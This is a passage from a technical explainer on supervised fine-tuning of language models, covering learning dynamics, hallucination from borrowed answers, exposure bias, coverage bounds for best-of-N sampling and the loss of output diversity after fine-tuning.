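Because the push is linear in $p$, its average over a dataset is 1 minus the mean token probability. For the models and datasets in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, the average is about 0.19 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematical solutions, 0.5 on medical reasoning and 0.99 on the character puzzles. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the parameters do not necessarily move five times as far on the puzzles as on the mathematics. Within a batch, though, low-probability tokens still have the most influence on the direction of the update.

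The push never exceeds 1, whereas the loss has no upper limit. A token with probability 0.001 has half the loss of a token with probability 0.000001 (6.9 against 13.8 nats), but their pushes are almost equal. One nonsensical token in the data therefore can't produce an unlimited update through the logits, but it can produce as large a push as a token that teaches the model something important. Some alternative losses reduce the push on improbable tokens. *On the Generalization of SFT*, for example, proposes multiplying each token's loss by its probability.

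### How a step on one prompt changes the answers to others

In a real model the logits are not parameters. A step changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so training on one question also moves the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this influence into three factors. Let $x_u$ be the prompt used for the update, $y_u$ its target token, $e_{y_u}$ the one-hot target and $x_o$ some other prompt whose answer we observe. For a single token, the change in the log probabilities on the other prompt is approximately

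$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, \left[\, p(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_{y_u} \right]$$

The bracket on the right is the error signal, the same logit gradient as before. It supplies the size and direction of the update.

$K$ measures how similarly the model processes the two prompts. It is a matrix, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, in which each entry pairs a logit from one prompt with a logit from the other. The entry is the dot product of the two logits' gradients with respect to the parameters. It is large when the same changes in the weights would move both logits, and near zero when the logits depend on the weights in unrelated ways. Multiplying $K$ by the error signal turns a push on the logits of $x_u$ into a change in the logits of $x_o$.

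$A$ depends on the model's current predictions on $x_o$. It subtracts the probability-weighted average of the logit changes from each logit change. The same correction left token 4 almost unmoved in the worked example. That example is the special case where $K$ is the identity matrix, because each logit was its own parameter.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After a step on an image of a 4, the network gives the label "4" more probability on other images of a 4 and on images of a 9, which look similar. Its predictions for dissimilar digits hardly change. Over many steps these influences build up, and the trained network confuses some pairs more than others, such as 4 with 9 and 5 with 3 or 8.

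For language models, each token of the target response contributes its own error signal, and the influence on another response is the sum of these contributions. This is tractable because teacher forcing fixes the earlier tokens, so we can treat them as part of the input. $K$ then compares prompts together with partial responses, so the formula also covers how one response influences another to the same prompt. Computing $K$ in full still takes a lot of computation, since each logit's gradient has one entry per model parameter. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies why models refuse harmless requests, uses the same decomposition to measure how prompts influence one another, but only for the first token of the response.

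The formula describes one step of plain gradient descent and is exact only when that step is infinitesimally small. To reason about many steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. In the digit network, the ranking of influences between classes settled after the early epochs (passes through the data), and the kernel changed much less late in training, the phase they consider closest to fine-tuning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that, in both language models and a toy model, influence between examples can peak sharply or change sign as the network moves from one stage of learning to the next. The stability assumption is probably safer for a short SFT run than for pretraining.

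*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this framework, shows how predictions can change over many steps. Ren trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and known class probabilities, and gave each example a single label. Some examples were hard, meaning that their label was not the most probable class for inputs like them. The network's prediction for a hard example first moved towards the true probabilities, then towards the example's own label.

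The decomposition explains the turn. Early in training, the many similar examples all have large error signals, and their labels average to roughly the true probabilities. As the network fits these examples, their signals shrink, while the hard example's own signal stays large and comes to have the most influence on its prediction. Similar examples can therefore supply the alternatives missing from a one-hot target, but only temporarily. A pretrained model starts with far better predictions than Ren's randomly initialised network, so the early phase may look different in SFT.

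### Following many possible answers through SFT

To test their account on language models, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, which pair each prompt with a preferred and a less preferred response. SFT used only the preferred responses. For 500 of the training prompts, they also prepared other responses, including paraphrases, answers to different questions and scrambled text, and recorded the log probabilities of these responses every 25 updates.

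The target responses became more probable throughout training. In one comparison, their average log probability rose from about −130 to −90 nats over eight epochs. Most of the other responses behaved differently:

| Response to the training prompt | Change in probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Target response | rises throughout |
| Less preferred response | rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's paraphrases of the target | rise slightly, then fall |
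| Preferred response to a prompt outside the training set | rises slightly, then falls |
| Unrelated English sentence | rises slightly, then falls |
| Words of the target in random order | falls throughout |
| Target response to another training prompt | rises throughout, more slowly than the target |

Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall by two opposing pressures. Learning the target also raises the probability of responses that resemble it, even if they share little more than being ordinary English. But probabilities must sum to 1, so the target's gain has to come from other responses. Early in training, the error signal is large and the resemblance is enough to raise similar responses. As the model fits the target, the signal weakens and the downward pressure prevails. Scrambled text resembles the target too little to rise. Preferred answers from outside the training set generally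 began to fall later than unrelated sentences, which fits this explanation because the preferred answers are closer to the targets in style.

A response can share the target's meaning without being similar to it in this sense. When Ren and Sutherland trained on ChatGPT's rewrites of responses, the probability of other text written by ChatGPT rose more than that of the original responses. Even a paraphrase that preserved the target's meaning soon lost probability. SFT on a single wording can therefore make another correct wording less likely, as Li and colleagues feared for "tea". If both wordings had been in the dataset, averaging over the data would have prevented this.

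These experiments only partly support the explanation. Because calculating $K$ would have taken too much computation, Ren and Sutherland estimated a lower bound on it from the changes in log probability that it was supposed to explain. The steady fall in the probability of scrambled text is a clearer test because they could predict it in advance.

### Borrowed answers and hallucination

The last row of the table is the most surprising. A response to another training prompt is usually a useless answer to this one, yet it gained probability throughout training while good paraphrases lost it. Ren and Sutherland give two reasons for the increase. The response resembles the target for this prompt, and the model also trains on its exact words as the target for another prompt. Comparable responses from outside the training set benefit only from the resemblance, and their probability eventually fell.

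Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may cause one type of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. In an example from Ren's thesis, a model is asked for Python code to calculate an F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy, and imports a function called "fscore" from a popular library. The library has no such function, but the name appears in informal discussions of the topic. Ren presents this explanation as a hypothesis and expects other types of hallucination to have different causes.

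Ren and Sutherland's experiment does not fully establish the hypothesis, because they measured the probability of a complete borrowed response under teacher forcing and did not count how often the models produced one. After the first dozen words, the preceding text is enough to identify the memorised response, and a model that has learned it will continue it correctly under almost any prompt. The response's total probability could therefore rise even if the model had become no more likely to begin it. Measuring the probability of the first few tokens separately would help settle whether it had.

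Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues offer better evidence that answers can spread between similar prompts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They taught a language model the countries of invented places and checked whether it still knew the countries of real ones. Some invented names combined parts of real names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. The model learned the countries for both kinds perfectly. When the model was taught a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points from its peak if the invented names resembled real ones, and by no more than 4 if they were identifiers.

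Unlike Ren and Sutherland, they measured similarity independently, by comparing the base model's internal representations of invented and real places before fine-tuning. In another test with four levels of similarity, the damage increased at each level.

Their explanation is a simplified version of the three-factor decomposition. They treat the model's factual knowledge as a store that pairs an internal vector $k$ for each place with an output vector $u$ for each country. To first order, a step that teaches the model that a new place is in country $a$ changes the logit of country $y$ for an old place by

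$$\eta \, \langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \, \langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote dot products and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current predictions for the new place. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the logit of "Greece" for Milan as well, because the two places have similar vectors. A random identifier produces the same push towards "Greece", but its vector has little in common with Milan's, so Milan's logits barely move.

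The formula also implies that a step towards "coffee" raises the logit of "tea" if the output vector of "tea" is closer to that of "coffee" than to the average prediction. Related tokens can therefore rise together in a real model, and the objection that every alternative loses is certain to hold only when the logits can move independently.

A change in logits alters the model's top answer only if another answer overtakes it. If "Italy" leads "Greece" by a wide margin for Milan, many small changes may leave the top answer the same, but a few can change it for a place where the right country leads only narrowly. Kaplan and colleagues' account therefore predicts that a fact is more likely to be lost when the learning rate is higher, when its place has more accumulated overlap with the new places, and when the right answer led by a smaller margin before fine-tuning.

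## What does a low loss guarantee about generated text?

SFT scores a model's prediction of each token in a target response given the tokens before it, but users read text that the model has sampled one token at a time. When the loss on new responses is close to its floor, the KL divergence between the data and the model is small, and by Pinsker's inequality the model's success rate is within $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ of the data's. If the divergence is 0.02 nats and the annotators answer 80 percent of prompts correctly, responses sampled from the model will be correct at least 70 percent of the time.

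This guarantee uses the divergence between distributions of whole responses, which usually grows with their length.

### Adding up errors over a response

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so the log ratio of its data probability to its model probability is a sum of log ratios, one per token. Averaging over responses from the data distribution gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

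$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here the prefix $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Each term measures the average difference between the two next-token distributions over prefixes from the data. If every term is 0.0001 nats, Pinsker's limit is 7 percentage points for responses of 100 tokens and 71 for responses of 10,000.

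Tokens that the model predicts perfectly add nothing to the divergence, so it doesn't have to grow with length. But in some cases no training method can prevent that growth. Chen, Huang and colleagues construct a family of models with a single adjustable parameter. For any method of estimating the parameter from $n$ responses of length $H$, some data distribution in the family leaves a divergence of at least $H/(4n)$ with probability at least 1/4. For 100 responses of 1,000 tokens, this bound is 2.5 nats.

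The chain rule also weights each prefix by its frequency in the data, so the loss does not constrain how the model continues prefixes that never occur there.

The loss does limit how often the model gets into such situations. If a model has probability $m$ of producing a response that has zero probability under the data distribution, the KL divergence is at least $-\ln(1 - m)$. With a divergence of 0.05 nats, such responses therefore make up at most 4.9 percent of samples.

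### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on prefixes from the data and generating from prefixes the model wrote itself. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits Bengio and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2015. They were concerned that small errors can grow because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In 2023, Yann LeCun expressed a similar worry as a formula. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, a response of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1 percent, 37 percent of 100-token responses would be entirely correct, but only 0.004 percent of 1,000-token responses would be.

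The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors in transformers are not independent, because transformers attend to their own earlier output, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall as a response proceeds. A model can also correct a calculation error a few lines after making it.

One way to measure exposure bias is to compare a model with a reference model on both kinds of prefix. *DistillLens* (2026), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, uses a metric that Arora and colleagues proposed in 2022. The metric adds up the small model's divergence from the larger one over text the small model generated, then subtracts the total expected without exposure bias. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a model that processes images and text, using 1,000 held-out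 examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the two totals widened with length. This does not by itself show that errors compound, because a constant excess error per token would also widen the gap.

It is unclear how much exposure bias matters for text. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis by Schmidt that questioned how large the problem is in open-ended generation. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found a considerable loss of quality when a model generated audio tokens, but notes experimental evidence that exposure bias may have little effect on text models.

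The evidence is clearer for long tasks in which earlier mistakes stay in the model's context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors after seeing their own past errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Removing older turns from the context improved performance considerably, but prompting the models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning occurs regardless of model size but disappears when models reason at length before answering. Even a perfect model of its training text might show some of this effect, because a text with one arithmetic mistake is probably more likely than average to contain another.

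### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Robotics researchers study the same problem under the name imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's behaviour. Training on a fixed set of the expert's recorded actions is called behaviour cloning. SFT is behaviour cloning where the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

Ross and Bagnell's classic 2010 analysis concerns a learner that makes a mistake on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps in situations the expert reaches. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake and gets no reward from then on. With an error rate of 0.001, it would lose about 5 steps' worth of reward in a task of 100 steps, but about 370 in a task of 1,000. When a mistake anywhere in the task is unlikely, the lost reward is roughly $\varepsilon H^2/2$ for a task of $H$ steps, so it grows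 with the square of the task's length.

This result motivated methods such as DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action. The bound for DAgger grows only linearly with length if the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added error. Training language models on their own responses has a similar motivation.

### Why the log loss can avoid a penalty for length

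*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can do much better when it minimises NLL. The classic analysis used the average rate of wrong actions. In responses of 1,000 tokens, a rate of 0.001 could mean one mistake in every response, or one response in a thousand that is wrong throughout, and a bound based only on the average rate has to allow for the first case. Minimising NLL fits the distribution of whole responses, which distinguishes the two cases.

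Their proof begins with a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate models that includes the expert. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the maximum likelihood model $\hat p$ chosen from $n$ demonstrations satisfies

$$\sum_y \left(\sqrt{\hat p(y)} - \sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

on average over prompts. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which stays finite even when the KL divergence is infinite. The length of the responses does not appear on the right.

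To turn this distance into a bound on performance, suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both have produced the same tokens. The probability that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether we follow the expert's responses or the learner's. After a disagreement, the learner can lose at most the whole reward $R$, however badly it continues. Foster and colleagues conclude that the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

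$$\frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The shortfall is at most 1.4 percentage points with a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations, a reward of 1 for a correct response and $\delta = 0.05$. This bound does not depend on the length of the responses.

Human annotators answer the same prompt in different ways. For experts like these, the bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. The bound still doesn't depend on length if the total reward is bounded.

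The result rests on several assumptions:

- One of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, a condition called realizability.
- The model uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each position, $\ln|\Pi|$ would grow with length.
- The total reward has a fixed limit, such as one grade for the whole response. If every token earned its own reward, $R$ would grow with length.
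- The training finds the model with the highest likelihood.

Even when these conditions hold, the number can be useless for a large model. If $\Pi$ includes every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion, far more than the number of examples in any SFT dataset. Finer measures of complexity give smaller values, but the result is more useful as evidence that length need not matter than as a prediction about a particular model.

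In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not significantly widen the gap between learner and expert. The gap did grow with length on a language-like task, in which transformers had to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences. A measure of complexity based on the expert networks' weights also rose with length, which supports this explanation. Longer sequences can therefore still widen the gap by making the expert's behaviour harder to learn.

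Noise in the demonstrations may also restore the dependence on length. According to *Compatibility Matters* (2026), Sriraman and colleagues proved that when expert feedback is noisy, training on the learner's own responses reduces the required number of examples from exponential to polynomial in the length.

### When no candidate matches the expert

The guarantee is much weaker without realizability. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* constructs cases in which the best available model has a squared Hellinger error of $\varepsilon^2$, but maximum likelihood selects one with an error of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens. With responses of 1,000 tokens, a best possible error of 0.001 could grow to nearly the maximum. Changing the loss helps only partly, because any loss that sums separate terms for each token multiplies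 the best possible error by a factor at least proportional to $H$ in the worst case. One known estimator avoids this factor, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested the role of realizability on number puzzles and mathematics problems. They created experts by training a base model with RL, then fine-tuned a student, the same base model, on the experts' responses. The student could represent these experts by construction, and SFT matched their performance. Training on the student's own responses did not improve it further. When the targets came from a much stronger model, or from ground-truth solutions to the puzzles, SFT fell well short.

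These results fit the theory, but they do not show that the student was unable to represent the other targets. An expert derived from the student's own base model is also closer to the student's starting point, so its behaviour may be easier to learn.

### The coverage profile

For many uses, a model doesn't need to match the data distribution closely, as long as it gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile, the probability that a response from the data has at least $N$ times as much probability under the data distribution as under the model:

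$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Lower values are better, despite the name. In the earlier example, the true probabilities of answers A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.625, 3 and 2. $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ is therefore 0.5, the combined true probability of B and C, while $\mathrm{Cov}_3$ is 0.3 and $\mathrm{Cov}_4$ is zero.

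The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so a low divergence limits how often the ratio can be large. Writing the ratio as $r$, the divergence equals the average of $r \ln r - r + 1$ over responses from the model, because the average of $r$ is 1 when the model can produce every response in the data. This expression is never negative. Where $r \ge N$, it is at least $r(\ln N - 1)$, and averaging $r$ over those responses gives exactly $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. Hence, for $N$ greater than $e$,

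$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}{\ln N - 1} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

If the divergence is 1 nat, $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is at most 1/5.91, or 0.17. A divergence of 10 nats is only 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, but $N$ must then be about 10⁴⁴ before the bound falls to 0.1. Chen and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions come close to this bound, so it cannot be much tighter in general.

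Coverage matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose half the responses in the data are correct, and the model gives each correct response a hundredth of its probability in the data. A single sample is then correct 0.5 percent of the time, but 500 samples include a correct one 92 percent of the time. With a perfect checker, the success rate of best-of-500 sampling equals pass@k with $k = 500$.

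More generally, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half and a program draws at least $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples, its expected reward falls short of the data distribution's by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$. For example, if $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, 922 samples are enough to come within 6 percentage points. Conversely, for any model there is a task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. That task rewards only the responses that the model underweights most, so real tasks may be easier.

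Chen and colleagues' main theorem is that maximum likelihood can achieve good coverage even when the KL divergence is large. Each response that a model underweights by a factor of $N$ adds $\ln N$ nats to its loss, compared with the true distribution. A model that underweighted many responses this much would almost certainly have a lower likelihood than the true distribution, so maximum likelihood would not select it. The bound depends on the amount of data and the complexity of the candidate models, and has no explicit term for response length.

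The theorem concerns the exact maximum of the likelihood, which training may not reach. In a simplified class of models, Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of ordinary gradient descent can give worse coverage on longer responses. Normalising the size of each gradient removes this dependence on length, and they speculate that optimisers such as Adam have a similar benefit.

### A rare answer missing from the sample

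If an answer is missing from the dataset, the maximum likelihood model's KL divergence is infinite, as with answer C in the earlier example, but coverage suffers much less. Chen and colleagues show this with a Bernoulli model, which has only two possible answers. If the rare answer has a true probability of 0.01, about 37 percent of datasets with 100 responses lack it. For those datasets, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is only 0.01, the rare answer's true probability, for every $N \geq 2$.

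With 1,000 responses, the rare answer's observed frequency is at least half its true probability about 97 percent of the time, so the model rarely underweights it by more than a factor of two. Coverage is good in both cases, because an answer rare enough to be missing from the sample matters little. In general, the fraction of the data that the model fails to cover shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

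Good coverage on average does not guarantee coverage of every answer. If the only correct answer is rare, a model that gives it zero probability will never generate it, and one that gives it a tiny probability might need impractically many samples.

### A falling loss with worsening coverage

Coverage can also get worse while the loss improves. Chen and colleagues found this when they trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs. The prompt listed a graph's connections, and the response was a path from one node to another. Every graph had four valid paths, but the data contained only one of them. They pretrained the model on a balanced mixture, then fine-tuned it on data in which 90 percent of the graphs used one rule for choosing between odd- and even-numbered nodes and 10 percent used the opposite rule. The prompt determined which rule applied, but the calculation was too difficult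 for the model to learn.

The KL divergence fell steadily during fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then worsened in the second half of training. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model cannot tell the two kinds of graph apart and divides all its probability between the two candidate paths.

| | Equal probabilities | 90 percent on the common rule |
|---|---|---|
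| KL divergence in nats | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_5$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| One sample is correct | 50% | 82% |
| At least one of eight samples is correct | 99.6% | 95.7% |

A 90/10 split gives the lowest loss this model can reach, and it works better than equal probabilities when drawing a single sample. With eight samples, equal probabilities work better because the model then finds the path on almost every graph. The decline came from minimising an average loss on unbalanced data with a model that could not tell when each rule applied. Repeated data was not the cause, since every batch contained fresh examples.

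For large $N$, coverage predicted best-of-N performance better than the KL divergence did, while for small $N$ the two were about equally useful. Choosing the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the lowest loss can therefore be a mistake if developers plan to sample many responses. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament that compares the probabilities each pair of checkpoints gives to held-out responses. It selects the checkpoint whose probabilities are least often lower than another checkpoint's by a factor of $N$. In their experiment, this method selected better checkpoints than the KL divergence did.

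In another experiment, they trained models on graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL divergence grew linearly with length, but coverage did not change. They designed the data to produce this contrast by making 94 percent of the graphs easy and including a small share that the models could not learn. On most of the difficult graphs, half the layers offered a choice between two nodes, so a model that guessed evenly would find the target path with probability 1/16 on the shortest graphs and 1/4,096 on the longest. Coverage at a small $N$ can therefore stay constant while the number of samples required for the hardest prompts rises steeply.

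### How far the theory applies to SFT

Chen and colleagues developed their theory mainly to explain pretraining, though they note that its separate prompts and responses more closely resemble SFT. Their simplifications include realizability, the assumption that the model class contains the true distribution. Without it, maximum likelihood can choose a model with worse coverage than another candidate. They also assume that prompts come from the same distribution during training and later use, which is often untrue of SFT. Good coverage is provably necessary for best-of-N to succeed across all possible tasks, but the minimum conditions for successful RL remain unknown.

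Chen and colleagues' coverage measure also treats different wordings as different responses. A model that underweights "Paris." by a factor of 1,000 may still answer correctly with "It's Paris". They therefore suggest measuring coverage of final answers when only the answer matters. Coverage of final answers is never worse than coverage of whole responses, and can be much better.

Developers cannot calculate either value exactly for human-written responses, for the same reason that they cannot calculate the KL divergence. They can calculate both exactly for whole responses written by another language model if its probabilities are available.

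## Does fine-tuning make answers less varied?

Fine-tuned models usually give less varied answers than their base models, and SFT alone can cause this. The size of the effect depends on what counts as a different answer. If a model answers the question about France with "Paris.", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", the three responses differ in wording but have the same meaning. Diversity is the extent to which a model's responses to one prompt differ over repeated sampling, and researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree.

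### Measuring variety

Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of several sampled responses to the same prompt overlaps. BLEU, a score from machine translation, reflects how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the responses, with each scored against the others. It ranges from 0 to 100, and a higher score means less varied responses. Self-BLEU takes little compute but doesn't measure meaning. "She won the race" and "She lost the race" share three of their four words, while "He was thrilled" and "It made him very happy" share none.

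NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that each have many good answers, measures variety by meaning. A trained classifier groups responses that are equivalent for practical purposes, and the Distinct score is the number of groups, so ten responses score between 1 and 10. Classification errors affect the score, and *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) gives the classifier's accuracy as 79 percent. Distinct also ignores group sizes, so ten responses score 2 whether they split five and five or nine and one.

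Neither measure depends on the quality of the responses. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested a loss designed to increase variety. It gave Mistral-12B a Distinct score of 9.5 but a usefulness score of 1.3 out of 10, compared with 6.6 and 4.3 after ordinary SFT.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. It reflects variety only when that variety helps to solve a problem, and it ignores differences among correct solutions. It also requires answers that a program can check. A model that solves every problem the same way each time has a perfect pass@k, so pass@k indicates variety only when compared with pass@1, the accuracy of a single sample.

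Other studies use a separate model to turn each response into a vector called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then average the distances between pairs of responses. Embeddings can miss similarities in how texts develop. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training with methods meant to preserve diversity.

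Different measures of variety can give opposite results. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three question-answering benchmarks, sampling five explanations for each answer. Variety fell in all nine comparisons when measured by Self-BLEU, which scores how much the explanations overlap. The proportion of distinct word pairs fell in six and rose in three. The two measures still gave conflicting results when the comparison included only questions on which both versions chose the same answer, with explanations cut to equal length. A model's explanations can apparently become more similar to each other while using a wider range of word pairs.

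### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested the effect of SFT on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models with the standard cross-entropy loss for one pass through Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses generated by an OpenAI model. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which compresses the original weights to 4 bits each, freezes them and trains a small set of added weights. They then sampled ten responses to each of 129 short instructions and ten endings for each of 100 stories. A larger language model rated quality from 0 to 5.

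| Model | Instructions: Self-BLEU | Instructions: quality | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 → 44.5 | 3.8 → 4.2 | 11.4 → 22.5 | 3.9 → 4.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 → 45.0 | 3.8 → 4.3 | 12.3 → 24.5 | 3.7 → 4.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4 → 35.9 | 2.6 → 3.8 | 9.3 → 23.8 | 2.9 → 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.2 → 44.5 | 3.5 → 4.2 | 11.5 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 4.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 31.5 → 44.9 | 3.8 → 4.1 | 24.9 → 22.3 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
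| Phi-4-14B | 17.6 → 46.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 13.8 → 24.8 | 3.4 → 4.8 |

On short instructions, every model's responses overlapped much more after SFT, and their judged quality rose. The same happened on stories, except with Qwen-3-8B, whose Self-BLEU (a measure of overlap between responses) fell slightly from an unusually high starting point. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to Qwen's earlier post-training, because even without an instruction template, the model kept attempting step-by-step reasoning instead of finishing the story. They therefore recommend models without prior post-training for such comparisons. Mistral-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Pythia-12B meet this condition, and the responses of all three became less varied on both tasks.

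The results were broadly similar with another dataset, UltraFeedback. Llama-3.1-8B's Self-BLEU on short instructions was 52.7 without the 4-bit compression and 44.5 with it, so the compression may have hidden some of the narrowing.

Earlier, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured how each step of a controlled training pipeline changed a model's diversity, in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They distinguished variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. The distinction matters because a model can be unsure of the next word at many points and still tell the same joke every time. Their motivating example was ChatGPT, which they describe as notorious for knowing only a handful of jokes. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that this work mainly covered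 small models from the Pythia family.

### Separating SFT from later training

Released chat models have usually gone through preference training and RL as well as SFT, so comparing them with base models does not isolate the effect of SFT. Many people first associated narrow output with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, an early post from the company Conjecture, questioned this link. It found narrower output from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained with SFT, than from text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF.

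Developers of open models now release a checkpoint after each training stage, which allows a more direct test. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from four stages of OLMo-2-7B: the base model, SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RL with checkable rewards. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. To measure variety, they tested how well another base model could predict the last response from the earlier ones. If the last response is easy to predict, the set is repetitive. They multiplied the last response's remaining unpredictability by a measure of coherence so that random text would not score well.

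On 150 general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RL. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total fall on these instructions, and a little under two thirds on 39 prompts from NoveltyBench.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) reached a different conclusion about the same OLMo 2 7B pipeline. In its story-writing experiments, DPO reduced diversity much more than SFT did, and the final RL stage had little effect. One of its measures was recall, which estimates how much of the range of human-written text a model's output covers. Since the checkpoints were the same, the disagreement must come from the prompts, the sampling or the measures, so SFT's share of the narrowing can vary with these choices even for a single model.

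The effect also depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through training. The Think version's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after SFT and had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero version had only RL. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, removed the reasoning and measured the average distance between embeddings of the final answers.

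| Version | After SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7% | 93% |

Diversity is given as a percentage of the base model's. Think lost most of its diversity in SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct kept more after SFT but lost more in DPO, and the two versions ended at about the same level. RL-Zero stayed close to the base model's diversity but was much less accurate than Think. It solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93 percent.

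The chat template complicates all such comparisons. Yun and colleagues (2025) found that the special tokens marking the speakers' turns considerably narrow a model's output, even at high sampling temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more probable. Khoriaty and colleagues prompted the base model without a template and the later stages with their own, so part of the drop they measured at SFT may depend on the template. Karouzos and colleagues tested another feature of the format by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on the six tasks with checkable answers, but the variety of final answers hardly changed, so the reasoning format was not what made those answers similar.

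### Better single answers, worse repeated sampling

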